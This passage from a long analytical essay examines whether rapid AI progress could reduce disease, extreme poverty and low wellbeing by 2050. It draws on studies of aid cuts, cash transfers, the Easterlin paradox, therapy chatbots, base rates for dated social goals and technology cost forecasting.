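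CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* describes a study in *The Lancet Global Health* that projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 on current trends and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe. The study relies on an association between aid and lower death rates in 93 countries, some of which might have improved anyway. If even the lower figure is right, the cuts will cause more deaths a year than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect rapid AI progress to prevent from the three diseases in 2050. The comparison isn't exact, because the study covers all causes of death.

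### Which parts AI could change

AI can already help diagnose disease and advise health workers. Since 2021 WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which is useful where there are no radiologists. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reported on 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Reviewing doctors found that staff who had an AI adviser made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But there was no significant difference in whether patients later said they felt better. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a study would need to be much larger, or follow sicker patients, to show whether the tool saves lives.

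New inventions could also make delivery easier. Amodei's best argument for this is that malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it, whereas a single-dose vaccine would need only one visit. The current vaccines, which 25 countries are rolling out, take four doses. He also suggests gene drives, which spread an inherited change through wild mosquitoes and could wipe out the species that carry malaria without treating millions of people.

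A gene drive would avoid most of the logistics but would need political consent, probably from several neighbouring countries. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government stopped a research project that had just released genetically modified mosquitoes, even though they carried no gene drive.

The most ambitious target for tuberculosis is WHO's aim to cut deaths by 95% between 2015 and 2035. WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025) states that this will take breakthroughs such as a new vaccine. The only existing vaccine dates from 1921 and protects adults poorly. Clinical Services Journal's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* reports 18 candidates in trials, six of them in phase 3. AI came too late to design most of these, but it might help design better successors. A good vaccine would protect even people who are never diagnosed.

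### The price of ending extreme poverty

Extreme poverty also has known remedies in economic growth and cash payments. The World Bank estimated in June 2025 that 808 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, would live on less than $3 a day that year. Most of them are in sub-Saharan Africa.

Most of the reduction in extreme poverty so far has come from economic growth. China's growth lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty and accounts for 75% of the world's reduction over 40 years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Economic growth in low and middle income countries*. Pritchett argues in *Why “poverty” at low-bar poverty lines can no longer be the goal* that the extreme poverty line is too low to be a good goal for development. Close to half the world's people live on less than $8.30 a day, the World Bank's poverty line for upper-middle-income countries.

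*What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of reducing poverty directly, through cash payments. It uses household surveys from 23 countries that contain half of the world's poor. Cutting the poverty rate in those countries from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. It would cost about $31 billion if governments knew exactly how poor everyone was, but they have to guess from things they can observe, such as the materials of a person's house, so a lot of the money goes to people who need less or none of it. For the whole world, the cost would be about 0.3% of GDP.

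That is roughly $350 billion a year, a small share of the world's income but more than all foreign aid, which peaked at $250 billion in 2023. The world could already afford to end extreme poverty by this definition. AI might make the payments easier to afford by making the world richer, but it is less clear that it would make rich countries more willing to pay.

AI could make aid less wasteful by helping governments identify who is poor. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning on mobile phone records to choose who would receive cash aid. Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this method wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than choosing the poorest areas. A full register of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one.

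Economists have tested cash payments unusually well. In rural Kenya, Egger and colleagues (2022) studied payments of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. Each dollar added about $2.50 to the local economy, and prices barely rose. Later research on the same programme found that infant deaths fell by almost half. But the effects on earnings may not last. In Uganda, young people who received group grants of about $400 per person earned 38% more than a comparison group after four years, but the comparison group had caught up after nine. A forecaster should therefore treat the $350 billion as a yearly bill that continues until poor economies have grown.

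### Could AI make poor countries grow faster?

Amodei is less confident about what AI can do to reduce poverty than about what it can do in biology. He thinks economies are intrinsically more complex and more constrained by people, and he doubts that an AI could or should plan one. He also worries about corruption, since corruption and poverty make each other worse. Still, several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century after their governments made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports. He suggests that AI advisers could help other governments do as well or better.

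His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years, and raise much of the rest of the developing world above America's present level.

Even with such growth, those dates are too optimistic. Amodei puts income per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000, and China's is about $13,000. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The region's population is also growing by about 2.5% a year, so reaching China's level would take about 12 years. It would take about 27 years with 10% growth, as in East Asia, and well over a century with 4%, which is close to sub-Saharan Africa's recent pace. To pass America's $75,000 within ten years at 20% growth, a country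 would have to start at about $12,000 even with no population growth, and India and Indonesia are far below that.

No large region has ever grown by 20% a year for a decade. Amodei presents that rate as a goal rather than a prediction, so the lack of precedent doesn't refute him, but it does make the rate a poor central forecast.

AI could also slow economic development in poor countries. Countries have usually become rich by moving workers from farms to factories and later to services. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI and automation could reverse what developing countries have gained from world trade. These technologies reduce the need for labour, which poor countries have in abundance, and for natural resources, which many of them export. They also favour a few companies, mostly in rich countries.

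To see how this might happen, suppose (with invented numbers) that four garment workers in a poor country earn $6,000 a year between them, and a machine that could replace them costs $20,000 a year. A clothing company builds its factory where the workers are. If AI brings the cost of the machine down to $5,000 a year, the company can build near its customers instead, and the poor country loses the factory jobs that would have been its first step out of farming. AI that answers customers' questions or writes software could also block the later step into services, perhaps sooner, since it needs no robots.

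The World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025) reports that in five Southeast Asian countries between 2018 and 2022, industrial robots helped create about 2 million jobs for skilled workers in formal employment but displaced about 1.4 million less skilled workers. Total employment rose, but the displaced workers were the ones a growing factory sector is supposed to lift out of poverty. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) similarly warns that AI could reverse a long period in which poorer countries were catching up.

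Researchers' expectations follow the same pattern. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and wellbeing. It found that 55% of those on income expected benefits, while 57% of those on inequality expected harm. Over half of the studies were purely conceptual, so these figures reflect opinions more than measured effects. But both expectations could be right, in which case average income could rise quickly while extreme poverty fell slowly.

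### How long new technology takes to spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will determine how quickly AI has effects. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve in months, but organisations take decades to change.

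Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

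Historically, new technologies have been slow to spread between countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 166 countries adopted each of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the delay was much shorter for recent technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich countries do but use them much less intensively. A product's arrival in a country therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most people there benefit from it.

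AI has taken much less than 45 years to spread. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its launch in November 2022 and 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 55% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2025. After the same number of years on the market, the personal computer had reached about 20% and the internet about 30%. Use is lower in poorer countries. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the global North and 14% in the global South used AI in the second half of 2025.

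Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the change, because many people use AI only occasionally. In the same American surveys, workers used it for 5.7% of their working hours. A better objection to their argument is that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting itself. Factories had to reorganise around electric motors, but an AI that can do a whole job remotely might fit into an organisation much as a new employee does. This could make adoption very fast in software or accounting.

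It would help less in a health system. Anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot in a minute without permission, but a new tuberculosis test can save lives only after a regulator approves it, a ministry funds it, clinics train staff, and deliveries arrive on time. The steps also depend on one another. When software spots more suspicious X-rays, more people need laboratory tests, and in 2025 only 59% of newly diagnosed patients got a recommended rapid test as their initial test.

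Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. HIV treatment took about 20 years to reach half of the people living with HIV worldwide, from the first effective drug combinations in 1996 to about 2016, despite the largest commitment any country had ever made against a single disease. Lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, is spreading faster, helped by the clinics and supply chains that HIV programmes had already built. If its funders meet their target, it will reach 3 million people by 2028, four years after the trial results. UNAIDS estimates that 20 million people need preventive HIV drugs, so lenacapavir would fit Amodei's range if it reached half of them by 2034, ten years after the trial results. That would require donors to reverse their cuts or poorer governments to replace the money.

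## Whether health and wealth raise wellbeing

Even if better medicines and higher incomes reach nearly everyone, people might rate their lives about the same as they do now. *Feasible future global scenarios for human life evaluations* (Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith, 2019) compared surveys from 2005–2007 with surveys from 2014–2016. Average incomes had risen by 17% and healthy life expectancy by 2.6 years, but people's ratings of their lives on the Cantril ladder had hardly changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects life satisfaction to stay almost flat while health and incomes improve. Whether better health and higher incomes will raise wellbeing therefore needs a separate forecast.

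### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. Economists now call this pattern the Easterlin paradox and have extended it to many countries. At any one time, richer people and people in richer countries report higher satisfaction. But over the long run, satisfaction does not seem to rise faster in countries whose incomes grow faster.

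Easterlin's main explanation was that people compare themselves with others. A 20% pay rise moves a worker ahead of her neighbours only if they don't get one too. People may also get used to what they have. If he was right, AI growth that raised everyone's income at once would raise each person's satisfaction much less than a pay rise for that person alone.

Researchers broadly accept the first half of the paradox but still argue about the second, according to *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026). The main evidence for the second half comes from an earlier paper of the same name by Easterlin and O'Connor (2020). They used two datasets. One combines the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, covering 67 countries for an average of 27 years, and the other is the Gallup World Poll, covering 123 countries for 12 to 15 years. They estimated each country's long-run trends in satisfaction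 and GDP per person, and found no significant relationship between the two trends in either dataset.

That result depends on leaving out formerly communist countries whose surveys began after their economies had collapsed. Easterlin and O'Connor argue that these surveys covered only the recovery, and that satisfaction and income rise together in any recovery. When they include these countries, they find a significant positive relationship. Among these countries, however, satisfaction did not rise faster in those whose economies grew faster.

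The best-known critics are Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers. Their paper *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008) found a clear link between average satisfaction and GDP per person, with no income level beyond which the link stopped. *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* (Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers, 2010) used surveys from 140 countries to test whether people care only about relative income. It found that a given percentage difference in income goes with about the same difference in satisfaction between countries as between people in one country. If people cared only about how their income compared with their compatriots', people in rich countries would be no more satisfied than people in poor ones.

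Stevenson and Wolfers also looked at whether satisfaction rose as countries grew richer. Easterlin had found no link between growth and satisfaction in nine European countries with data up to 1989. In data up to 2007, satisfaction rose with income in eight of the nine, and the relationship was statistically significant in six. Japan had long been the standard example of growth without rising happiness, but the survey questions there had changed over the years. After adjusting for this, Stevenson and Wolfers found that Japanese satisfaction had risen about as much as comparisons between countries would predict.

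Easterlin's side replies that people in rich countries may be satisfied for reasons other than income, since many of these countries were the first to protect workers and build a social safety net. O'Connor adds that Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while its average life satisfaction fell. Sacks and colleagues themselves found in the World Values Survey that satisfaction responds more to income over short periods than over long ones, and they accept that booms and recessions may explain part of the link.

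The long-run effect of growth on wellbeing is probably positive, but smaller than the differences between countries suggest. It also seems to depend on the kind of growth. O'Connor describes research in which satisfaction was more likely to rise alongside growth where inequality was stable or falling and social ties did not weaken. This matters for AI because it could raise both average incomes and inequality.

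### What doubling the world's income would do

Sacks and colleagues found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so going from $500 to $600 a year adds as much as going from $50,000 to $60,000. As a formula:

gain in satisfaction = *b* × ln(new income / old income)

*Income and Happiness Across 156 Countries* (Clancy, 2026) uses data from 2010 to 2024. It estimates *b* at 0.78 when comparing countries with one another, so each doubling of income goes with 0.78 × ln 2, or 0.54, more points on the ladder. When it compares each country with itself over time, the gain is 0.93 points, perhaps because recessions and recoveries move income and satisfaction together.

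Easterlin and O'Connor report their results instead as the number of years a country would have to grow one percentage point faster to gain one point of satisfaction. Their two main estimates are 1,000 and 500 years, and the largest effect in any version of their analysis implies 100 years. An extra percentage point of growth doubles income in about 70 years, so these figures can be converted to the same scale as Clancy's.

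| Comparison | Source | Points gained per doubling of income |
|---|---|---|
| Between countries | Clancy | 0.54 |
| Within countries, over a few years | Clancy | 0.93 |
| Long-run trends, World Values Survey | Easterlin and O’Connor | 0.07 |
| Long-run trends, Gallup World Poll | Easterlin and O’Connor | 0.14 |
| Largest estimate in any version | Easterlin and O’Connor | 0.7 |

Gaining one point in a hundred years implies a larger effect of income than the one Clancy found between countries. The gain sounds small only because one percentage point of growth is small. The two main estimates, however, are low, although a result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

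If each doubling of income adds 0.54 points, doubling today's income would raise the world average from 5.44 to 5.98. That gain is less than a tenth of the 6.31-point gap between Finland and Afghanistan. For income alone to raise the world average to Finland's 7.76, the world would have to become about 20 times richer.

AI could plausibly make income per person in 2050 twice what it would otherwise be, which would happen if income grew by 5% a year from 2026 instead of 2%. This would add about half a point on the ladder if the comparison between countries is a good guide, and about a tenth of a point if the long-run trends are.

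Because satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, the effect of a gain also depends heavily on who gets the money. If *b* is 0.78 for everyone, then in a world where half the people earn $5,000 a year and half earn $45,000, doubling every income would raise average satisfaction by 0.54 points. The same total gain would raise the average by 0.29 points if it went only to the richer half, and by 0.94 if it went only to the poorer half.

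### Scenarios for 2050

Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith made one of the few projections of life satisfaction for the whole world. They used two material factors, income and healthy life expectancy, and four social ones: whether people have someone to count on in trouble, are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, see corruption as widespread, and give to charity. They estimated how changes in these six factors were associated with changes in each country's ladder score over about nine years. They then projected what would happen by 2050 if every country followed the best or worst recent trends, taken as the 90th and 10th percentiles across countries.

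Average world wellbeing was 5.24 in 2016. With the worst material trends, it falls to 5.1 by 2050. With the best, it rises to about 5.9 as income grows by 4% a year and nearly quadruples. The social factors produce a much wider range, from 3.4 to 6.9. In *Global well-being in coming decades hinges on non-material factors*, a summary from the researchers' university, McGill, Galbraith concludes that feasible changes in GDP are "very unlikely to play an important role" within 30 years.

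The estimates of what is feasible here are based on the recent past, and rapid AI progress could take growth outside that range. But at Clancy's rate of 0.54 points per doubling of income, incomes would have to rise more than eightfold to match the best social scenario, which would take growth of about 9% a year from 2026 to 2050.

The social range is probably too wide. A country in the top tenth over nine years may have been lucky or recovering from a setback, and few countries could keep up that pace for 34 years, let alone all of them at once. In the best case, the share of people satisfied with their freedom grows by nearly two percentage points a year, so many countries would reach 100% long before 2050.

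The estimates are also correlations, as Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith stress. The same survey asks people about their lives, their friends and their freedom, so a gloomy national mood could lower all the answers. Satisfied people may also find it easier to keep friends. If so, a policy that gave people more social support would raise satisfaction by less than the model implies.

Longer lives add almost nothing to wellbeing in this projection, because changes in life expectancy had no significant effect on changes in the ladder score. This is plausible because survey respondents rate how good their lives are now, so a 40-year-old who will live to 95 may give the same answer as one who will live to 85.

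### Treating the mind directly

AI might raise wellbeing more directly by improving mental health. Amodei thinks AI could advance neuroscience as much as he expects it to advance the rest of biology, and that most mental illness could be cured or prevented within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He expects this to come from new drugs, tools that measure and adjust the activity of brain cells, better models of how the brain computes, and better behavioural therapy, including an AI coach. He adds that he isn't an expert in psychiatric disease. New treatments would go through the same slow trials as in the rest of medicine, except for chatbot therapy, which already exists.

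In March 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used the chatbot, Therabot, and symptoms fell by an average of 51% among those with depression. Many depressed people improve without treatment, so the comparison with 104 people on a waiting list is a better measure of Therabot's effect. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it, on a scale that goes up to 27. The effect was 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression and 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety.

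Those are large effects, but people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which would be expensive for millions of users. A trial published in 2026 compared a chatbot designed for therapy with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. Both chatbots reduced depression, with no significant difference between them, but neither had a significant effect on the other outcomes, including anxiety. Neither trial can show whether the improvements last for years.

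Even a complete cure for mental illness would raise the world's average ladder score only modestly. About one person in seven had a mental disorder in 2021. Assuming a cure raised each of their scores by 1.5 points, the world average would rise by 0.21, though the cure would transform the lives of more than a billion people. To raise the average by a full point, treatments would also have to make healthy people more satisfied. Amodei expects this too, with far more frequent moments of joy, love and inspiration, but he bases this on such experiences existing and drugs sometimes triggering them. Nobody has shown that a treatment can make them a lasting part of ordinary life.

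Chatbots could also harm people by replacing friends. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse. Both findings could be true, since a conversation with a chatbot can comfort someone and still replace a phone call that would have kept a friendship going.

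The wider research is inconclusive. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that few studies of AI's social effects cover how people rate their own lives. Among those that do, the expected effects are mostly beneficial in 46% and mostly harmful in 41%. Many of the positive studies test tools designed to make people feel better.

### If nobody needs human work

AI might also lower wellbeing by taking away people's sense of purpose, which the philosopher John Danaher calls the severance problem. He argues that an activity is meaningful partly because it contributes to something good in the world, such as a cured patient or a new discovery. If machines do all of this better, they sever the link between people's activities and these outcomes, so a doctor could still study medicine but no patient would benefit.

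Amodei replies that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games although others are much better at them, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. Chess supports his view. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat anyone, but Chess.com still passed 100 million members in 2022. People also still run marathons, although cars have been faster than runners for more than a century. Danaher is sympathetic to this reply, and in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he defends a future in which people devote themselves to games.

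The popularity of chess is good evidence that people can enjoy an activity that machines do better. It is much weaker evidence that people would be content if nobody needed anything they did, because chess was never useful in the way that medicine is, and most chess players also have jobs, families or studies that matter to somebody else.

Unemployment and retirement provide better evidence about life without work. Unemployed people are much less satisfied than people with jobs, even after researchers allow for the lost income. However, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that when long-term unemployed Germans reached retirement, their satisfaction rose even though their daily lives had barely changed, because they were no longer breaking a social norm. This suggests that not working would be less painful than unemployment is today if hardly anyone worked. It may still be worse than retirement,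 because later generations would have no working life to look back on.

### Can the ladder record a large gain?

The highest possible answer on the Cantril ladder is 10. If each doubling of income adds 0.54 points, Finland's average would reach 10 after just over four doublings, and every Finn would have to answer 10. Either the relationship between income and satisfaction must weaken before then, or people must change what they mean by a 10.

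Health and wealth may already be raising wellbeing, even if the scores don't show it. The top of the ladder is "the best possible life for you", and a farmer in 1900 could not have imagined antibiotics or cheap flights as part of that life. Progress could leave the scores flat in two ways. On what economists call the hedonic treadmill, people's expectations rise with their circumstances and they feel no better. With rescaling, people feel better but rate their lives by a stricter standard.

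Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, tried to correct for rescaling with old American polls that asked people to rate both their present life and their life five years earlier. In 1959 the average rating of present life was 6.58. In 1964 people rated their lives five years before at 5.92 on average, 0.66 lower. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of that gap to bad memory, because Americans they asked to recall a rating from two weeks earlier gave answers that were 0.12 too low on average. They treat the remaining 0.54 as a shift in the scale. The 1964 average for present life, 6.81, would then have been 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

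Prati and Senik repeated this in five-year steps up to 2008. The corrected series rises substantially, broadly in line with GDP, and the Easterlin paradox disappears. But small errors build up over the nine steps. If people underrate their past by 0.3 points at each step instead of 0.12, the corrected rise shrinks by about 1.6 points. Prati and Senik also asked people about their income one and two years earlier, and found that memory errors did not grow with time. Memories of life satisfaction five years ago could easily behave differently, especially among people who believe that life generally gets better. They also accept that their data can't separate rescaling from the treadmill.

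Ukraine makes rescaling hard to dismiss, though. Its average life satisfaction was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, even though Russia had launched a full-scale invasion in between. If ladder scores can stay flat through a war, they could also stay flat after the end of cancer. A forecaster might therefore correctly predict a world average of 5.5 in 2050 but badly misjudge how much life had improved.

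Other survey questions would help. In 2023, the Gallup World Poll brought back its question about people's lives five years earlier, so by 2050 researchers could have a long series of remembered ratings for many countries. Interviewers could also ask people to rate a fixed description of someone else's life, and a fall in the average rating would suggest that standards had become stricter. Questions about how people felt yesterday, such as whether they felt enjoyment or worry, depend less on what they imagine the best life to be. When Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith repeated their projection with such feelings, only the social factors made any difference.

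None of these measures counts extra years of life. Clancy therefore also multiplied each country's ladder score by its life expectancy, much as the WELLBY does. The ladder score alone rose with income in 59% of 148 countries, and the combined measure did so in 72%. In countries where the combined measure rose between 2012 and 2024, longer life typically accounted for about a quarter of the gain.

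## Forecasting from past trends and comparable efforts

Most long-range forecasts of social goals draw on the past by looking at how similar efforts turned out, extending a trend, or building a model that combines many trends. For example, Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith projected how world life satisfaction would change if every country repeated the best or worst trends of the recent past. All of these methods have trouble accounting for a sudden jump in AI.

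### Choosing a reference class

People planning a project usually forecast how it will go by thinking about its particular obstacles and how to overcome them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors called this the inside view. A forecaster taking the outside view looks at how similar projects went. They pick a reference class of past cases, find the base rate of success, and adjust it for whatever is different this time.

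A forecaster estimating whether the world's age-standardised death rate from cancer will be at least 80% lower in 2050 than in 2023 could use earlier deadlines for beating cancer as a reference class. In the 1980s the US National Cancer Institute aimed to halve the American cancer death rate between 1980 and 2000, but the rate fell by about 4%. The American Cancer Society aimed to halve it between 1990 and 2015, and it fell by 26%. In 2003 the National Cancer Institute's director set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, and the death rate fell by about 17% over those 12 years.

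All three efforts failed, but three cases are too few to put the base rate at zero. A common correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success next time as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). Here that gives 1/5, or 20%. With so few cases, most of the 20% comes from the rule's starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely. The size of the shortfalls is better evidence, since the best effort achieved only about half of a 50% cut.

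Forecasters can also extrapolate from past global trends. For example, the age-standardised death rate from cancer fell by about 24% worldwide between 1990 and 2023, and at the same pace it would fall by another 20% by 2050.

A third class, diseases that got their first highly effective treatment, leads to a very different estimate, because deaths from such diseases can fall extremely fast. The American death rate from tuberculosis fell by 77% in the ten years after 1945, as antibiotics came into use. Deaths from testicular cancer fell by roughly two thirds in the United States after the drug cisplatin arrived in the 1970s. By this standard, an 80% fall in 27 years looks ambitious but not strange. But this class includes only diseases for which a treatment was found, so it can help estimate how fast deaths would fall if AI produced cures for most cancers, but not whether AI will produce them.

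For the question as worded, the failed deadlines and the slow trend are the better starting point, and they suggest a probability of a few percent. The forecaster then has to adjust for AI, and it is easy to adjust too much, because every project looks special to the people who run it. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to check the size of the adjustment. Suppose a forecaster starts at 3% and thinks that AI progress like that of 2026 is five times as likely if the goal will be met as if it won't. The odds rise from 3:97 to 15:97, or a probability of 13%. To get above 50%, the forecaster would have to think such progress is more than 32 times as likely if the goal will be met.

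### What happened to dated social goals

Governments and international bodies have set many social goals with deadlines, and these make a broader reference class for claims about AI.

| Goal | Set in | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicate smallpox | 1967 | End of 1976 | Last natural case in October 1977 |
| Eradicate polio | 1988 | 2000 | Missed: wild cases down by over 99%, but 99 people paralysed in 2024 |
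| Eradicate Guinea worm | 1991 | 1995 | Missed: 15 human cases in 2024, down from about 3.5 million in 1986 |
| Develop an HIV vaccine (US) | 1997 | 2007 | Missed |
| End suffering and death from cancer (US) | 2003 | 2015 | Missed: death rate down by about 17% |
| Prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's (US) | 2012 | 2025 | Missed: some drugs modestly slow the early disease |
| Halve the rate of extreme poverty from its 1990 level | 2000 | 2015 | Met about five years early |
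| Halve the share of people without improved drinking water from its 1990 level | 2000 | 2015 | Met in 2010 |
| Cut the death rate of children under five by two thirds from its 1990 level | 2000 | 2015 | Missed: down by 53% |
| Cut the maternal death rate by three quarters from its 1990 level | 2000 | 2015 | Missed: down by about 44% |
| Get 15 million people onto HIV treatment | 2011 | 2015 | Met in early 2015 |
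| Vaccinate 70% of people in every country against Covid-19 | 2021 | Mid-2022 | Missed: 58 of WHO's 194 member states got there |
| Sustainable Development Goals | 2015 | 2030 | Unfinished: 18% of assessed targets on track in 2025 |

The four goals for 2015 that count from 1990 are among the UN's Millennium Development Goals. Of the 12 goals whose deadlines have passed, three were met on time, and the smallpox goal was met ten months late. That gives a base rate of about a quarter, or a third if smallpox is counted as a success. The list is a selection of well-known goals, and small changes to it would change the base rate. Adding the malaria eradication campaign that WHO began in 1955 and gave up in 1969 would lower it. Adding the goal of eradicating rinderpest, a cattle plague, would raise it, because the last known outbreak was in 2001, nine years before the deadline.

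The unfinished Sustainable Development Goals look worse. In its 2025 report, the UN rated 18% of the targets it could assess as on track, 17% as making moderate progress, and 18% as having fallen below their 2015 level.

People had a known tool from the start for the goals they met or nearly met. Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication because one dose of vaccine protected people for years, the rash made cases easy to find, and no animal carried the virus. Health workers could therefore trace each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. Polio is much harder to eradicate because most infected people have no symptoms, children need several doses, and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine occasionally regains the ability to paralyse. There is no vaccine or cure for Guinea worm, and campaigners discovered only in the 2010s that large numbers of dogs in Chad carried it.

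The three American goals that needed a discovery all failed. But research can meet a deadline if the method is known. Scientists on the Human Genome Project planned to finish by 2005 and announced in 2003 that they had. These cases fit the distinction between hard but tractable problems and open ones, though they are too few to prove much.

Targets also succeeded when they were close to the existing trend. The poverty target was set in 2000 but measures progress from 1990, so it counts ten years of progress made before it existed, and China was already growing fast. Meeting such a target is weak evidence that setting it made a difference.

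An effort can, however, miss its deadline and still achieve a great deal. Polio paralysed about 350,000 people in 1988. Cases fell by 99% within a few decades, but the disease has still not been eradicated, 26 years after the 2000 deadline. Claims that AI will "end" a disease therefore deserve a much lower probability than claims that it will prevent most deaths from it.

### Extending a trend in cost

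Past trends often allow more precise forecasts when a goal depends on a technology becoming cheap, but a smooth curve can also mislead. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by the political theorists Fisher and Severini, gives an early example. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal output and derived a general law of accelerating progress. He concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

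A useful forecast has to include how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the cost of technologies. They assume that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + shock

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock is random, and its effect is permanent because each year starts from the previous year's actual cost. For example, a factory fire that raises prices this year also raises the forecast for every later year.

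The error of a forecast has two sources. Shocks pile up over the years, and the forecaster has only estimated the drift from limited data. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *m* the number of past yearly changes used, and *τ* the number of years ahead, then:

variance of the error ≈ *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term in the brackets comes from accumulated shocks. The second comes from uncertainty about the drift, and it grows faster because any error in the estimated yearly rate is repeated every year. With 33 years of data, the second term is larger for forecasts more than 33 years ahead. In practice, bad years also tend to follow bad years, and allowing for this roughly doubles the expected squared error.

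For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated a cost fall of about 10% a year and a typical shock of 15%. With those figures, the 95% range after 5 years extends a factor of about 2.5 above and below the central forecast. The factor is nearly 8 after 17 years and about 13 after 24 years, the time from 2026 to 2050. A cost forecast for 2050 should therefore have a very wide range, even for a technology with one of the steadiest records of progress.

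They tested the method by making forecasts from various past dates, using only the previous six years of data each time. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew much as the formula predicts. But they had already dropped 13 of the original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because these showed no statistically significant improvement. Someone who picks a new technology today doesn't know which group it will join, so the real uncertainty is greater than the test suggests.

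The forecast for solar panels started from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. It implied a median price of about $0.27 in 2024 and $0.15 in 2030, with a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024, ordinary panels sold for around $0.10 per watt, well below the median but within the forecast's 95% range.

Other forecasters did much worse on solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from models used in climate policy. On average, they projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6% a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implied a total fall of 23%, while the actual fall was 80%. Many modellers had assumed a minimum cost for solar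 power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

Those were outputs of models, and the models' makers often say they are not meant as forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) is a fairer test against human judgement. It compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from simple trends. The trend forecasts were closer, and their ranges contained the true cost much more often. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because government policies and markets changed the whole energy sector.

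Some of the trend models in that comparison used Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Unlike a trend over time, the law implies that people can speed up progress by producing more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it forecasts only slightly better than a trend over time. Production of a successful technology usually grows exponentially, so the two methods give nearly the same predictions.

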